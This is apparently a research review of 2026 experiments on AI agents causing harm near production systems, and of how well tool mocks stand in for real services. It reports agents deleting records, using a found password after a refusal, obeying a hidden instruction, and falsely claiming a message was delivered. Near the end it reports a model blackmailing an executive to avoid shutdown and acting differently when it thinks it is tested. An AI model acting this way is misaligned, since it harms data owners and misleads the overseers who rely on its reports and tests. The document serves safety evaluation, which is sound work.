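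The last two items require logs from many runs, including uneventful ones. UK AISI's report on its cyber tests comes closest to providing this data. It gives both the number of runs with live internet access and the number with unsanctioned actions, but it covers only one connection in an unusual kind of test. A company that tests a customer service agent would need to keep its own logs, even from months without incidents.

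## Experiments on what agents do when live systems are within reach

Experimenters can give an agent the same task many times and change one thing between runs, such as the wording of the request or the permissions on an account, so they can count uneventful runs as well as harmful ones. Six studies from 2026 ran such experiments in contained settings, where the "production" systems held invented data and almost none were connected to anything real.

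### Mistakes in a database, with and without an agent

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) compared three things that could affect how much damage such a mistake does: the model, the agent's permissions and the database software. They develop LibreDB Studio, a database tool, and disclosed that one of their products relies on databases' own read-only controls, which some results might favour. They published their hypotheses and main measure in advance but added many of the analyses after seeing the first results.

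In the first of the study's two measurements, a script, not a model, made 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or changing every row, in four relational databases (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite). The team repeated each mistake under different permissions, with and without a backup, and then tried to recover the data. In the second measurement, an agent carried out tasks in nine database systems, over 9,468 trials. The agent ran on small models that fit on a laptop, mostly with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

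Both measurements used an invented shop with a production area and a staging area. Every fiftieth production record was marked as under legal hold. A run counted as a permanent loss if the agent destroyed or altered a marked record without the task requiring it, and the database's own recovery features could not restore the record.

Without a backup, the scripted mistakes caused permanent loss in 17 of 21 cases on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, the losses fell to zero on all four. This is close to a best case, because nobody had done any legitimate work since the backup, so a restore had none to erase. On MySQL and MariaDB, the restore did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

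Narrower permissions gave less consistent protection. An account set up according to the vendor's advice can usually edit rows but not remove whole tables. These limits blocked every scripted command to drop a table, a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates. Nothing the team tried, including a filter for dangerous commands, stopped a clean-up meant for staging from running against production. The account had permission to delete rows in both places, so the database accepted the command.

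The agent trials had no backup, so only the database's default behavior could save the data. The table covers five of the nine systems, with 432 trials in each cell. "Original records" excludes trials in which the agent lost only a spare copy of the orders table.

| Database | Any permanent loss, default account | Any permanent loss, limited account | Original records lost, default account | Original records lost, limited account |
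|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |

The agents were no more careful on Cassandra, where they destroyed marked records in 62 trials with the default account. But Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. The team replayed the trials after the first results were in and found that it could undo every one of those losses. In the loss formula, Cassandra's default settings changed v, the recoverable share, but not p.

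Valkey's losses occurred partly because every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data, and the agent had to switch to database 1 to reach staging. In 23 of the 57 losses, the agent tried to empty staging with a command that empties the current database, but had not switched first. The researchers had told the agent which database was which.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. With the default account, the four main models caused permanent loss in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials.

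### How one task becomes a rate of 15.3%

The MySQL figure of 66 losses shows how much a rate can depend on the choice of tasks. One task lists the five production tables that the application uses and instructs the agent to remove anything else. The production area also holds `orders_backup`, a full copy of the orders table, which is not on the list.

1. The agent lists the tables, finds `orders_backup` and drops it.
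2. The scoring program compares the database before and after, and finds that the marked records in the copy have gone.
3. MySQL has no built-in way to restore a dropped table, and there is no other backup, so the program records a permanent loss. The original orders are untouched.

The team wrote each of the 12 core tasks in three wordings and gave each wording to four models three times, for 36 trials per task and 432 in total. The agents lost marked records in 66 of the 432 trials (15.3%), including 29 or 30 of the 36 trials of the tidying task. Without that task, the rate would have been about 9%.

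Repeating the same prompt with the same model gave the same outcome about 95% of the time, so the 432 trials were not independent. When Kaya and colleagues treated each worded task as a single unit, the 95% confidence interval ran from 7.2% to 25.0%, wider than the 12.2% to 19.0% that independent trials would give.

The limited account cut the number of MySQL trials with losses from 66 (15.3%) to 30 (6.9%). Nearly all of this improvement came from protecting the spare copy. Trials that lost only the copy fell from 35 to 1, while trials that lost original records fell only from 31 to 29. About a third of those 31 trials involved a support note with a hidden instruction to delete cancelled orders, a deletion the limited account allows. In 8 of 36 trials of a task about freeing disk space, the agent's command to empty or drop a table was refused, and it deleted the table's rows instead.

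The paper sensibly reports both counts. Dropping the copy was arguably not a mistake, because the request literally called for it. But an incomplete list is a poor reason to delete a production backup, and Grigorev and Crane both learned how much a missing backup matters.

### A planted password

The researchers had also left an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. They built a task to test whether agents would use it, but learned little because no agent found the password in any of the 288 trials. In 127 of these trials, the agent tried to log in under guessed administrator names, and the database rejected every attempt.

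In other tasks, agents did find the password. It appeared in a tool's output in 106 of the 4,032 main trials with limited accounts. The agent used it in 24 of those, nearly always after a refusal, and 2 of the 24 ended in permanent loss.

In the refund-agent example, the guessed chances of finding a credential, using it and doing damage with it were 1%, 1% and 10%. In this experiment they were about 2.6%, 23% and 8%, so p is about 0.0005, or 50 times the guess. Other teams should not adopt this number, because one model accounted for 20 of the 24 uses, and 18 of them came in a single task that the limited account had no permission to complete. The 23% figure is the most useful of the three, because the guess of 1% for using a credential once it is found looks far too low for an agent that has just been refused.

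### Requests that leave out the target

While Kaya and colleagues varied the permissions, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied how much the request leaves unsaid. They wrote 69 tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing and running software, such as deleting an old code branch or rolling back a staging release. Each task has one correct action and 32 versions of the request, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about the target and two about how far a mistake would spread. This gives 2,208 prompts. The tools, the environment and the correct action are the same in every version of a task.

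The team tested five combinations of agent software and model, with requests for human approval switched off. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4) ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Haiku also ran in Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex. A program checked the state of the environment after each run and recorded a violation if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

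The agents committed a violation in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, depending on the combination. The range in the paper's abstract is higher, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it covers only runs in which the agent acted. The reported shares of safe runs, violations and runs with neither add up to between 115% and 121% instead of 100%, so at least one of them is wrong. It is probably the third, since the first two agree with the separately reported rates of action. Ji and colleagues warn that individual rates carry sampling noise and put more weight on the trends.

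The share of safe runs varied most with how precisely the request identified the target. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe when the request named the exact object, but only 8.6% were safe when it used a vague phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". Vagueness about the action made less difference, lowering the share of safe runs from 50.9% to 29.4%.

Mentioning production made almost no difference to how agents behaved. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request said the work was on a contained system and in 64.0% when it said the system was shared or in production. When they acted, they did so safely in 42.4% and 43.0% of those runs, respectively. This suggests that even an up-to-date "(STAGING)" label on a tool may not make an agent more careful, though the warnings in the experiment were in the request, not in the tools' descriptions.

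Haiku asked a clarifying question in 38% to 45% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked one in 1.7%. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest shares of both safe successes (36.8%) and violations, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

### Doing more than a harmless task requires

An agent can understand its task and still do more than it was asked. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

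The researchers counted an action as "overeager" if the request had not authorised it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read a location they had marked as sensitive. Every scenario contained at least one trap that an overeager action would set off. Before including a scenario, the researchers checked that a scripted careless run set off more of its traps than a scripted cautious run did.

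The researchers tested 15 combinations of four agent products and six models. The average violation rate was 10.8%, ranging from 0.2% to 27.7%. A human check of 50 runs suggested that the scoring program missed no violations, but that about a quarter of the violations it flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario. The true rates may therefore be somewhat lower.

The researchers also tested whether a statement of what the user permits affects the rate. On 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, removing the statement raised the rate from 0.0% (95% interval 0.0% to 4.8%) to 17.1% (10.3% to 27.1%) with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers had chosen those scenarios by hand. When they also varied the wording, files and traps at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. In a rerun with another model, MiniMax-M2.7, the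 rate without the statement was 6.6%, compared with 21.1% in the original run. A written scope probably helps, but the large figure in the abstract is not a reliable estimate of how much.

The follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ran 500 tasks on each of 20 combinations of agent software and model. Of the 10,000 runs, 19.51% included an overeager action. In one task, the agent had to move an old database to a new structure. All four agents opened a settings file and copied a live production address and login into a new script, although they could have referred to the setting by name. Nothing broke, but anyone who later received the script would also have received the login.

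The rise from 10.8% to 19.51% does not mean that agents got worse, because SNARE's method raises the average by design. SNARE first tries many types of scenario, then spends more of its runs on the types that have already caused trouble. It also adds one or two nudges towards overreach to each scenario. This is a good way to find weaknesses.

Both papers conclude that the agent software matters more than the model. In the first, Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing, and 27.7% in Claude Code. The follow-up attributes 56% of the variation to the software and 21% to the model. But their safety rankings differ. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first study, at 0.2% to 4.5%, and the highest rate in the second, 57.20%, when it ran the GLM-5 model. The follow-up used different scenarios and also counted files the agent added or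 deleted without being asked, which may explain part of the reversal. Given this disagreement, neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing an agent.

### Rebuilding published incidents

These experiments all used situations that researchers invented. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from real incidents, including the Replit deletion. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to collect reports and build an offline copy of each incident, along with a control that lacks only the reported cause. If agents do harm in the copy but not in the control, the reported cause is probably correct.

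Researchers used 253 reports to build 108 replications of 96 incidents, then ran five models three times in each condition. Ordinary program code, not a model, determined whether harm had occurred. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions where the cause blamed for the incident was present, and in at most 1% of control sessions.

The paper says that it reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications, which needs some unpacking. These were the results of the main runs:

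| Outcome | Replications |
|---|---|
| Harm, clearly more often than in the control | 32 |
| Some harm, but chance could explain the difference | 23 |
| Some harm, with no completed control | 2 |
| No harm | 51 |

The five models repeated 57 of the 108 reported mistakes, or 53%, and the statistical evidence is solid for 32, or 30%. The team then retested the 51 that they had not repeated. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 of these, and the team reproduced 16 more by allowing more turns or adjusting the replication to fit the report better. Adding these 39 to the 57 gives 96, or 89%. That is the share of reported mistakes that at least one model could make, so it overstates the share that current models still make.

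In the Replit replication, the agent works during a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives is broken. According to the project's notes, the tests and the live site share one database. The test suite rebuilds the executives table each time it runs, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair deletes 1,206 production records. The models did so in about half of the sessions, and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. This is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous. It is weaker evidence about Lemkin's case, because the agent there ran a command meant to change the database, which is a much less innocent step than running tests.

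Another replication concerned an OpenAI agent that got into Australian government health portals. A browser in the test environment had a saved sign-in, and the models used it to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. They did not enter the area in any of the 30 control sessions.

Wang and colleagues also tested a warning, added after each tool result, that named the hazard and its consequence. It reduced the rate of harm for all five models, and to 2% for Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%, so this test evidently used situations in which agents nearly always caused harm. A team can write such a warning only if it already knows about the hazard, and a team that knows its tests wipe the production database would do better to change the tests.

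The results of the replications depend on which model builds them. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original replications, the total amount of harm was similar, but 5 of the 11 incidents recurred in one version and not the other.

### Leaks during ordinary office work

An agent can also do harm by passing on what it reads. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested this with 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing help articles. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) covers three large, unnamed models. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times per model, for 720 runs in all.

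The institutes deliberately left the environment untidy. A code repository, for instance, held files and history unrelated to the task, so the agent had to decide what to read. Most tools in the data-leak test worked on local copies. The exception was Slack, a workplace chat service, which the institutes found hard to reproduce, so they used a live connection to a real workspace.

In one task, the agent had to schedule a meeting with an outside company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting included a private remark that the agent's employer might sue the company. In a safe run, the agent mentioned the remark only to colleagues. Each task had its own yes-or-no questions about behavior like this, which another AI model answered from the full record of the run. A run counted as fully safe only if it passed every safety question that applied.

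No model was both fully correct and fully safe in every run. Each institute had designed six of the tasks, and on each set of six, each model met both standards in between 15.0% and 58.3% of its runs. The report gives no confidence intervals, but each figure comes from about 60 runs, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

Model B's safety depended heavily on the tasks. It was fully safe in 119 of 120 runs of the tasks that Singapore had designed, but in only 60 of 106 runs of the Korean ones.

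A model can also look safe because it is bad at the job. For example, an agent that fails to send an email cannot leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues excluded questions where this happened from the safety score and counted them separately. These questions made up as much as 19.1% of the safety questions for one model.

### Clearer instructions, narrower privileges and newer models

Several of these experiments changed one factor and kept the others the same, or nearly the same. This table uses each study's own definition of a violation.

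| Change | Study | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the exact target instead of using a vague phrase | Ji and colleagues, runs with an action only | 91.4% | 32.1% |
| Place the work on a shared or production system instead of a contained one | Ji and colleagues, runs with an action only | 57.6% | 57.0% |
| State what the user permits | Qu and colleagues, GLM-4.6, 76 chosen scenarios | 17.1% | 0.0% |
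| Limit the database account | Kaya and colleagues, MySQL, original records | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Limit the database account | Kaya and colleagues, Valkey, original records | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Use a newer model | Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 against five others | 15% to 35% | 12% |

Clearer instructions help most when they supply a fact the agent needs, such as which branch to delete, while general warnings help much less. In a replication of the first stage of the Hugging Face attack, Wang and colleagues forbade agents to message one another, but 39 of the 50 agents that could not finish their task still posted on a shared board.

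Narrower privileges can bring the rate of loss to zero, but only if they remove the operation that causes it. Most of the damage on Valkey came from commands that empty a whole database, which an application can work without. On MySQL, agents lost original records mainly by deleting or changing rows, and few applications could work without permission to do either. The protection also fails if the agent finds a credential with broader privileges.

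The evidence on newer models is encouraging but limited. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, with a 95% interval of 9% to 18%. This result covers only 63 of the 108 replications, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 and a set-up error removed another 15. It is consistent with Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 attack, in which newer models caused severe harm less often. The database study found no such improvement. Its newest and largest model was much better at ordinary tasks than two smaller models from the same family, but it caused permanent loss in 12.7% of trials, compared with 12.0% and 10.8% for the others.

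### From an experimental rate to an incident rate

None of these percentages is the chance that an agent will cause harm in a normal working session. The researchers put a hazard into nearly every task, and most sessions at work probably contain none. The chance p for a single run is roughly

p = h × q

where h is the share of runs that contain such a hazard and q is the chance of harm when it is there. The experiments estimate q. If q is 25%, and one run in 10,000 contains a comparable hazard, p is 0.000025. If one run in ten contains it, as might happen in a staging environment with a shared database, p is 0.025, or a thousand times higher. The same experiment is consistent with both.

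The estimates of q are uncertain too. Ji and colleagues switched off human approval. In a more cautious workplace, approval would prevent some violations, so the true rate seems unlikely to be higher there, although they describe their rates as a "lower-bound stress test". In the institutes' evaluation, some agents showed signs of knowing they were in a simulation, and they might behave differently if they believed the data was real. The database study tested only small models and no commercial agent.

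A team can estimate h by inspecting its own test environments. It can estimate q by running the agent it uses on its own tasks, with copies in place of any live systems. Wang and colleagues put the cost of running all their replications on one model at between $0.54 and $47.

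## Tool copies and mocks, and how well they stand in for the real thing

A team can learn how often its agent would cause harm by testing it on copies, but only if the agent treats the copies much as it would treat the real systems. Substitutes range from one line of prepared text to the vendor's own software. The more elaborate ones usually behave more like the real service, but they take more work to build or run, and some bring back part of the exposure the team wanted to remove.

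### Six ways to answer a request to send an invoice

Suppose a company is testing a billing agent with a tool called `send_invoice`. In production, the tool calls an online invoicing service, which records the invoice and emails it to the customer. One risk is that the agent bills a customer twice. This can happen if the service records the invoice but its reply gets lost, so the agent treats the call as failed and sends the invoice again.

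A mock with fixed answers returns "sent, invoice 1001" every time. It never fails, so the agent never has a failed call as a reason to send a second invoice. The mock can also cause a mistake. If the agent requests the customer's invoices and gets a prepared list without number 1001, it may reasonably conclude that the invoice was lost.

A language model can write the tool's replies instead. It reads the tool's description, the agent's request and the conversation so far, then produces a plausible reply, such as a timeout or an error about a closed account. Nobody has to program these cases in advance. But a few steps later, the model's replies may no longer account for invoice 1001, or it may accept a due date that the real service would reject.

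A simulated service is an ordinary program with its own database. If the agent bills a customer twice, each call adds a row, so the team can find the double bill afterwards by counting the rows. The agent will only encounter a lost reply if a programmer thought to include one in the simulation.

If the company can run the real invoicing software itself, it can install a copy in a container with an empty database and a mail program that stores messages without delivering them. The copy handles duplicates and due dates by the same rules as the production system. Many commercial services run only on the vendor's machines, so the company can't copy them this way.

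For those services, the vendor may offer a test mode. The request goes to the vendor's non-live system, which typically applies many of the same checks but moves no money. The team has to find out how the test mode differs from the live service, for instance whether it emails the address on the invoice.

If the test uses the live service, a customer receives two bills. A careful team can reduce the harm by invoicing only a colleague's account, but nothing stops the agent from choosing a different customer.

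| What answers the call | Exposure it removes | Exposure that remains | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | Effects on the service and its customers | Whatever the agent can reach by other routes | Very low: edit the text when the format changes |
| A language model | The same | Also, the model's provider receives the contents of each call | Low for each tool, plus a charge for each call |
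| A simulated service | The same | Real records in its database could leak | High: programmers must follow changes in the real service |
| Real software in a container | Effects on the live service | Possible leaks, and any outside connections the software makes | Moderate: match versions, load records, reset between runs |
| Vendor test mode | Real bills and payments | The vendor receives the data, and a live key would make the connection live | Low: the vendor maintains it |
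| The live service | None | All of it | No copy to maintain, but mistakes to undo |

The order is approximate. For example, a test mode that skips emails handles email less realistically than a container that stores them. A team can also use different substitutes for different tools, and a fixed answer is enough for many tools.

Researchers use a similar scale for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 agent safety benchmarks by how realistic their environments are. In 34, agents use structured tools in an isolated setting. Four use real tools in containers, one has a language model simulate the tools, and one uses live systems.

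### ToolEmu

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. At the time, testing an agent on a new tool usually meant building that tool or a sandbox for it, but ToolEmu needs only a description of the tool. When the agent calls a tool, GPT-4 writes what the tool would have returned, and the agent continues as if the call had gone through. A model then grades the run for harm.

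According to Li, Fung and colleagues, ToolEmu covers 311 tools in 144 test cases and takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found were real-world risks. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. If the 68.8% share also applies to that agent's failures, about 16% of its runs had a failure that was a real-world risk.

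The remaining 31.2% is the share of ToolEmu's alarms that reviewers rejected. Li, Fung and colleagues call it the false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of safe runs wrongly flagged, which can't be calculated from the 68.8%. The 68.8% also doesn't account for failures that ToolEmu missed.

A false alarm can occur because the emulated tool does something the real one would refuse, such as paying money into an account that doesn't exist, or because the grading model wrongly flags a harmless action. About seven in ten alarms were valid, which is good for a method that needs no working tools, but not accurate enough to rely on the failure rate without checking it. A team that uses model-generated tool responses should therefore have somebody read the flagged runs before acting on them.

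### ClawsBench

A simulated service can drift away from the original without anyone noticing, because the programmers who built it tend to test it against their own understanding of the original. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, tested theirs against recordings. They built simulated versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, each with its own database, and checked them in four steps:

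1. A script sends requests to a real account and records the replies.
2. The team sends the same requests to the simulated service and compares the results, including which fields appear, what type of value each holds and what the request changed.
3. The team turns the comparisons into automated tests, 328 in all.
4. A coverage map records which functions the team has built, recorded and tested.

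The comparison exposed 11 recurring classes of bug. In the most common, the simulated service returned a complete record after a change, while the real one returned only a few fields. In others, the simulation gave an empty value where the real service left the field out, lacked items that every real account has, or made the wrong change after an action. Li, Choe and colleagues fixed all 11 classes before testing any agents. They also documented 65 quirks (surprising features) of the real services.

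Some of these bugs sound trivial but can affect what an agent does. Suppose the simulated invoicing service replies to each new invoice with the full record, including the total, while the real service replies with only the invoice number. An agent that typed $12,000 instead of $1,200 would see the mistake in the simulation's reply. On the real service, it would have to look up the invoice to see the total, and it might not do that.

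Recording the exchanges requires a live connection, but the risk is acceptable because a script with known requests uses the connection, rather than an agent that chooses its own. The recordings go out of date, however. Li, Choe and colleagues made or refreshed theirs within two weeks of the experiments, and a team that wants equally recent recordings next year will have to make them again.

The 169 recorded exchanges used in the check cannot cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. The simulations include only 189 of the 248 functions in the real services, and only 45 of Slack's 83. They also omit rate limits, delays and simultaneous use by several people, so ClawsBench would not reveal a failure that happens only when a colleague is editing the same document.

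A mock that stores state reveals some harm that fixed answers would hide. A program compares each database before and after the run, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. When asked to clean up a mailbox once, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent filters, which would have kept sorting the user's mail. In another task, the simulated Slack replied that a channel did not exist. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, sent the message to Slack's built-in bot and reported that it had reached the right person. A mock that always answered "sent" would have made both agents look successful.

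### Mocks derived from production tools

ClawsBench took a lot of work to build and covers only five services, while a company's agent may use hundreds of tools. Two companies have instead used language models to simulate their production tools' responses.

Dialpad sells business phone and customer-support software. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe the company's mocks of 281 tools from its production catalogue. They rejected mocks that return fixed answers because the right reply depends on the customer's account, company policy and what has already happened in the conversation. They rejected live tools because they have rate limits, could change real customers' data, and often have no isolated test version.

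Each mock keeps the production tool's interface, so the agent finds and calls it in the usual way. A language model behind the interface receives the tool's definition, the agent's request, the conversation so far and a description of the invented customer's situation. It checks the request against the definition and returns a structured answer. The tester can also simulate a failure. In the invoice example, the tester could have the first reply get lost and see whether the agent checks before sending again.

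Dialpad took its test scenarios from about 350,000 real support transcripts, so the requests should be more typical than ones a researcher invents. But it kept only 500 of 1,800 candidate scenarios, all ones where GPT-5.5 could complete the conversation. This removes scenarios in which the mocks gave unusable answers, but probably also some of the difficult situations in which an agent is most likely to act rashly.

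Scoring is harder here than in ClawsBench. A rule-based program checked whether the agent had called the required tools, recovered from any calls to unavailable ones, and ended the conversation. Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral AI, passed in 86.8% of scenarios. Five language models then judged the same conversations more fully and, on average, passed only 10.8%. The judges disagreed, with GPT-5.4's pass rate ranging from 33.8% with the strictest judge to 58.6% with the most lenient. Laskar and colleagues do not compare these scores with results from live customers, so the fidelity of the mocks is unknown.

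Nubank, a digital bank with its largest operations in Brazil, did make such a comparison. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents with Snowglobe, a simulator made by Guardrails AI. Two of the authors work for Guardrails AI, which has a commercial interest in the result.

Snowglobe keeps no database. It handles a tool call as follows:

1. Before the test, it reads the definitions of the agent's tools and works out how they relate and what form each answer must take.
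2. It creates simulated customers. Each has a few facts, such as a replacement card in the post, and a plan for how those facts change during the conversation.
3. When the agent calls a tool, Snowglobe sends the call to the language model that is playing the customer.
4. That model uses the customer's facts to write an answer in the right form, and the agent receives it as if it came from the bank's systems.

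Using the same model to supply both the customer's story and the bank's records avoids the work of building a simulated bank, and no conversation can affect another. It may also make the test too easy in one respect, because the story and the records will probably agree more often than they do in real life. Real customers misremember which card they cancelled, and an agent that believes them may cancel the wrong one.

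Only tools that store or change something need a stand-in. Alcobaça and colleagues let read-only connections, such as searches of the bank's help articles, stay live. They acknowledge that the method doesn't test the bank's own systems, including their delays, stored state and side effects. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulator to the agent, and the tool definitions, examples, logins and customer profiles needed continual adjustment to match production.

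### Nubank's comparison with real conversations

Alcobaça and colleagues compared Snowglobe with a simpler simulator that lacked its planning. In the simpler simulator, one language model played the customer and another answered the tool calls. They ran four versions of a card-delivery agent that had already served real customers. A language model marked each conversation on five points, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. The table gives the average failure rate across these five points.

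| Agent version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions. It put five of the six possible pairs of versions in the right order, while the simpler simulator got two right and ranked the best version last.

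This is encouraging, but four versions are very few. A random ordering would get at least five of the six pairs right one time in six. Snowglobe was also no better than the simpler simulator at predicting the failure rates themselves. Both missed the real figure by an average of about 5.7 percentage points, and the simpler one was closer on three of the four versions. The simpler simulator ranked the versions poorly largely because of one big error, on version 4. Since the simulators also created customers differently, the comparison can't show whether more consistent tool answers made the difference.

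The simulated customers were not very lifelike either. They typically wrote 111 words in a conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. Seven Nubank specialists read 100 conversations without the tool calls and correctly identified 77 as real or simulated.

After more than 16,000 simulated conversations, Nubank chose an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) and adjusted the prompt. In a live trial, some customers got the new agent and others the old one. The share who finished without asking for a person was 8.8 percentage points higher with the new agent, with no clear difference in satisfaction. So simulation can lead a team to a good choice. Alcobaça and colleagues report no live trials of candidates that did badly in simulation, so their results don't show how often simulation rejects good ones. All these measures also concern quality of service, and a simulator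 that ranks agents correctly on those might still rank them wrongly on rare destructive actions.

### Realism and unsafe rates

Li, Fung and colleagues conclude that agents behave unsafely more often in more realistic benchmarks, as we would expect if crude substitutes made agents look safer than they are. Their main example is OpenAgentSafety, in which agents use a real shell, browser and messaging tools inside containers. Harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of the tasks that offered an opportunity for it, compared with 23.9% for ToolEmu.

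ToolEmu's 23.9% and OpenAgentSafety's 50% to 86% are not comparable. The first figure is for the safest agent only, while the second is a range. The benchmarks also use different tasks, models and scoring methods, and ToolEmu is older. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

Li, Fung and colleagues also ran the same 12 models on four benchmarks, so differences between models can't explain differences between the benchmarks' results. Two of the benchmarks test prompt injection. On InjecAgent, which is in the less realistic category, ten of the 12 models never followed the planted instructions in 50 attempts. On AgentDojo, which Li, Fung and colleagues place in the container category, those ten models followed them in 50% to 100% of cases. This fits the theory, but the two benchmarks also used different attacks and tools.

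Realism can't be the whole explanation, because benchmarks with the same level of realism also give different results. Which risk a benchmark tests evidently matters a great deal too. ODCV-Bench, another container benchmark, tests whether agents break rules under pressure to hit a target. Claude Opus 4.6 was unsafe in 12% of its ODCV-Bench runs and 100% of its AgentDojo cases. For Grok 4.20, the figures were 67% and 40%.

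Another explanation is that agents get more done in realistic environments, including more that is harmful. ClawsBench tests this more cleanly because it changed the agents' instructions but kept the simulated services the same. It ran all six models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with and without a guide to the tools and a set of working rules.

| ClawsBench in OpenClaw, range over six models | Without the guide and rules | With both |
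|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 0% to 8% | 39% to 63% |
| Safety tasks with a harmful action | 0% to 4% | 7% to 23% |

The rules warned against leaks and hasty deletions, yet harmful actions became more common because the agents could now act. The environment was exactly as realistic as before. Differences in agents' ability to act may also explain part of the gap between container benchmarks and simpler ones. This is still a reason to distrust poor mocks, because a low rate of harm means little if the tools barely work. A team should always read the rate of harm next to the rate of completed tasks.

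More accurate copies could also lower the measured rate of harm. A real invoicing service rejects some wrong requests, so an emulator that accepts everything will record harm that the real service would have prevented.

To isolate the effect of realism, a researcher would have to keep the agent, tasks, instructions and scoring the same and change only what handles the tool calls. For `send_invoice`, that might mean running the same 200 billing tasks on each of the first five substitutes. Neither Li, Fung and colleagues nor Li, Choe and colleagues did this, and the latter concede that they cannot confirm whether simpler mocks would have produced different scores. Results vary widely between benchmarks, and realism plausibly contributes, but nobody can yet say how much.

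### When a model recognises a test

A copy can be accurate in every technical detail and still show signs that it isn't the real service. In ClawsBench, the simulated services displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled". GPT-5.4, running in OpenClaw, treated this as a reason to stop and refused 39 runs across 21 tasks, but in OpenAI's Codex it saw the warning and carried on. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of harmful actions in OpenClaw, 7%, and Li, Choe and colleagues attribute part of that to these refusals, so a flaw in the mock made the model look safer. The model may have refused because it thought the service was broken, without suspecting a test.

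Agents can also find clues that they are being tested by exploring their environment. All six models in ClawsBench explored in ways the tasks did not require, such as listing environment variables or trying to open the databases directly. None got past the protections in 7,224 runs, but some found variables with names beginning with "CLAW" that gave the simulated services' addresses. A model that knew of the benchmark could have inferred from those names that it was being tested.

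In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats. Those models are now old, and a model that answers this question well when asked may not consider it while working.

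Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In one of its invented scenarios, Claude Opus 4 manages a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. When the researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

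If the belief caused the difference, a test that the model recognizes as a test could understate the rate of blackmail by a factor of eight. But the model reached its own conclusion in each run instead of being assigned one by the researchers, and whatever led it to believe the story may also have led it to act. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026, after studying its models' attacks on real companies, that what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its actions.

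In those attacks, the models mistook real systems for simulated ones and did things they might have avoided had they believed the harm was real. A model that recognises a test may therefore behave better than it would in production, because it expects to be checked, or worse, because it expects nobody to get hurt. Since test results can be too favourable or too unfavourable, a team cannot correct them by adding a margin in one direction.

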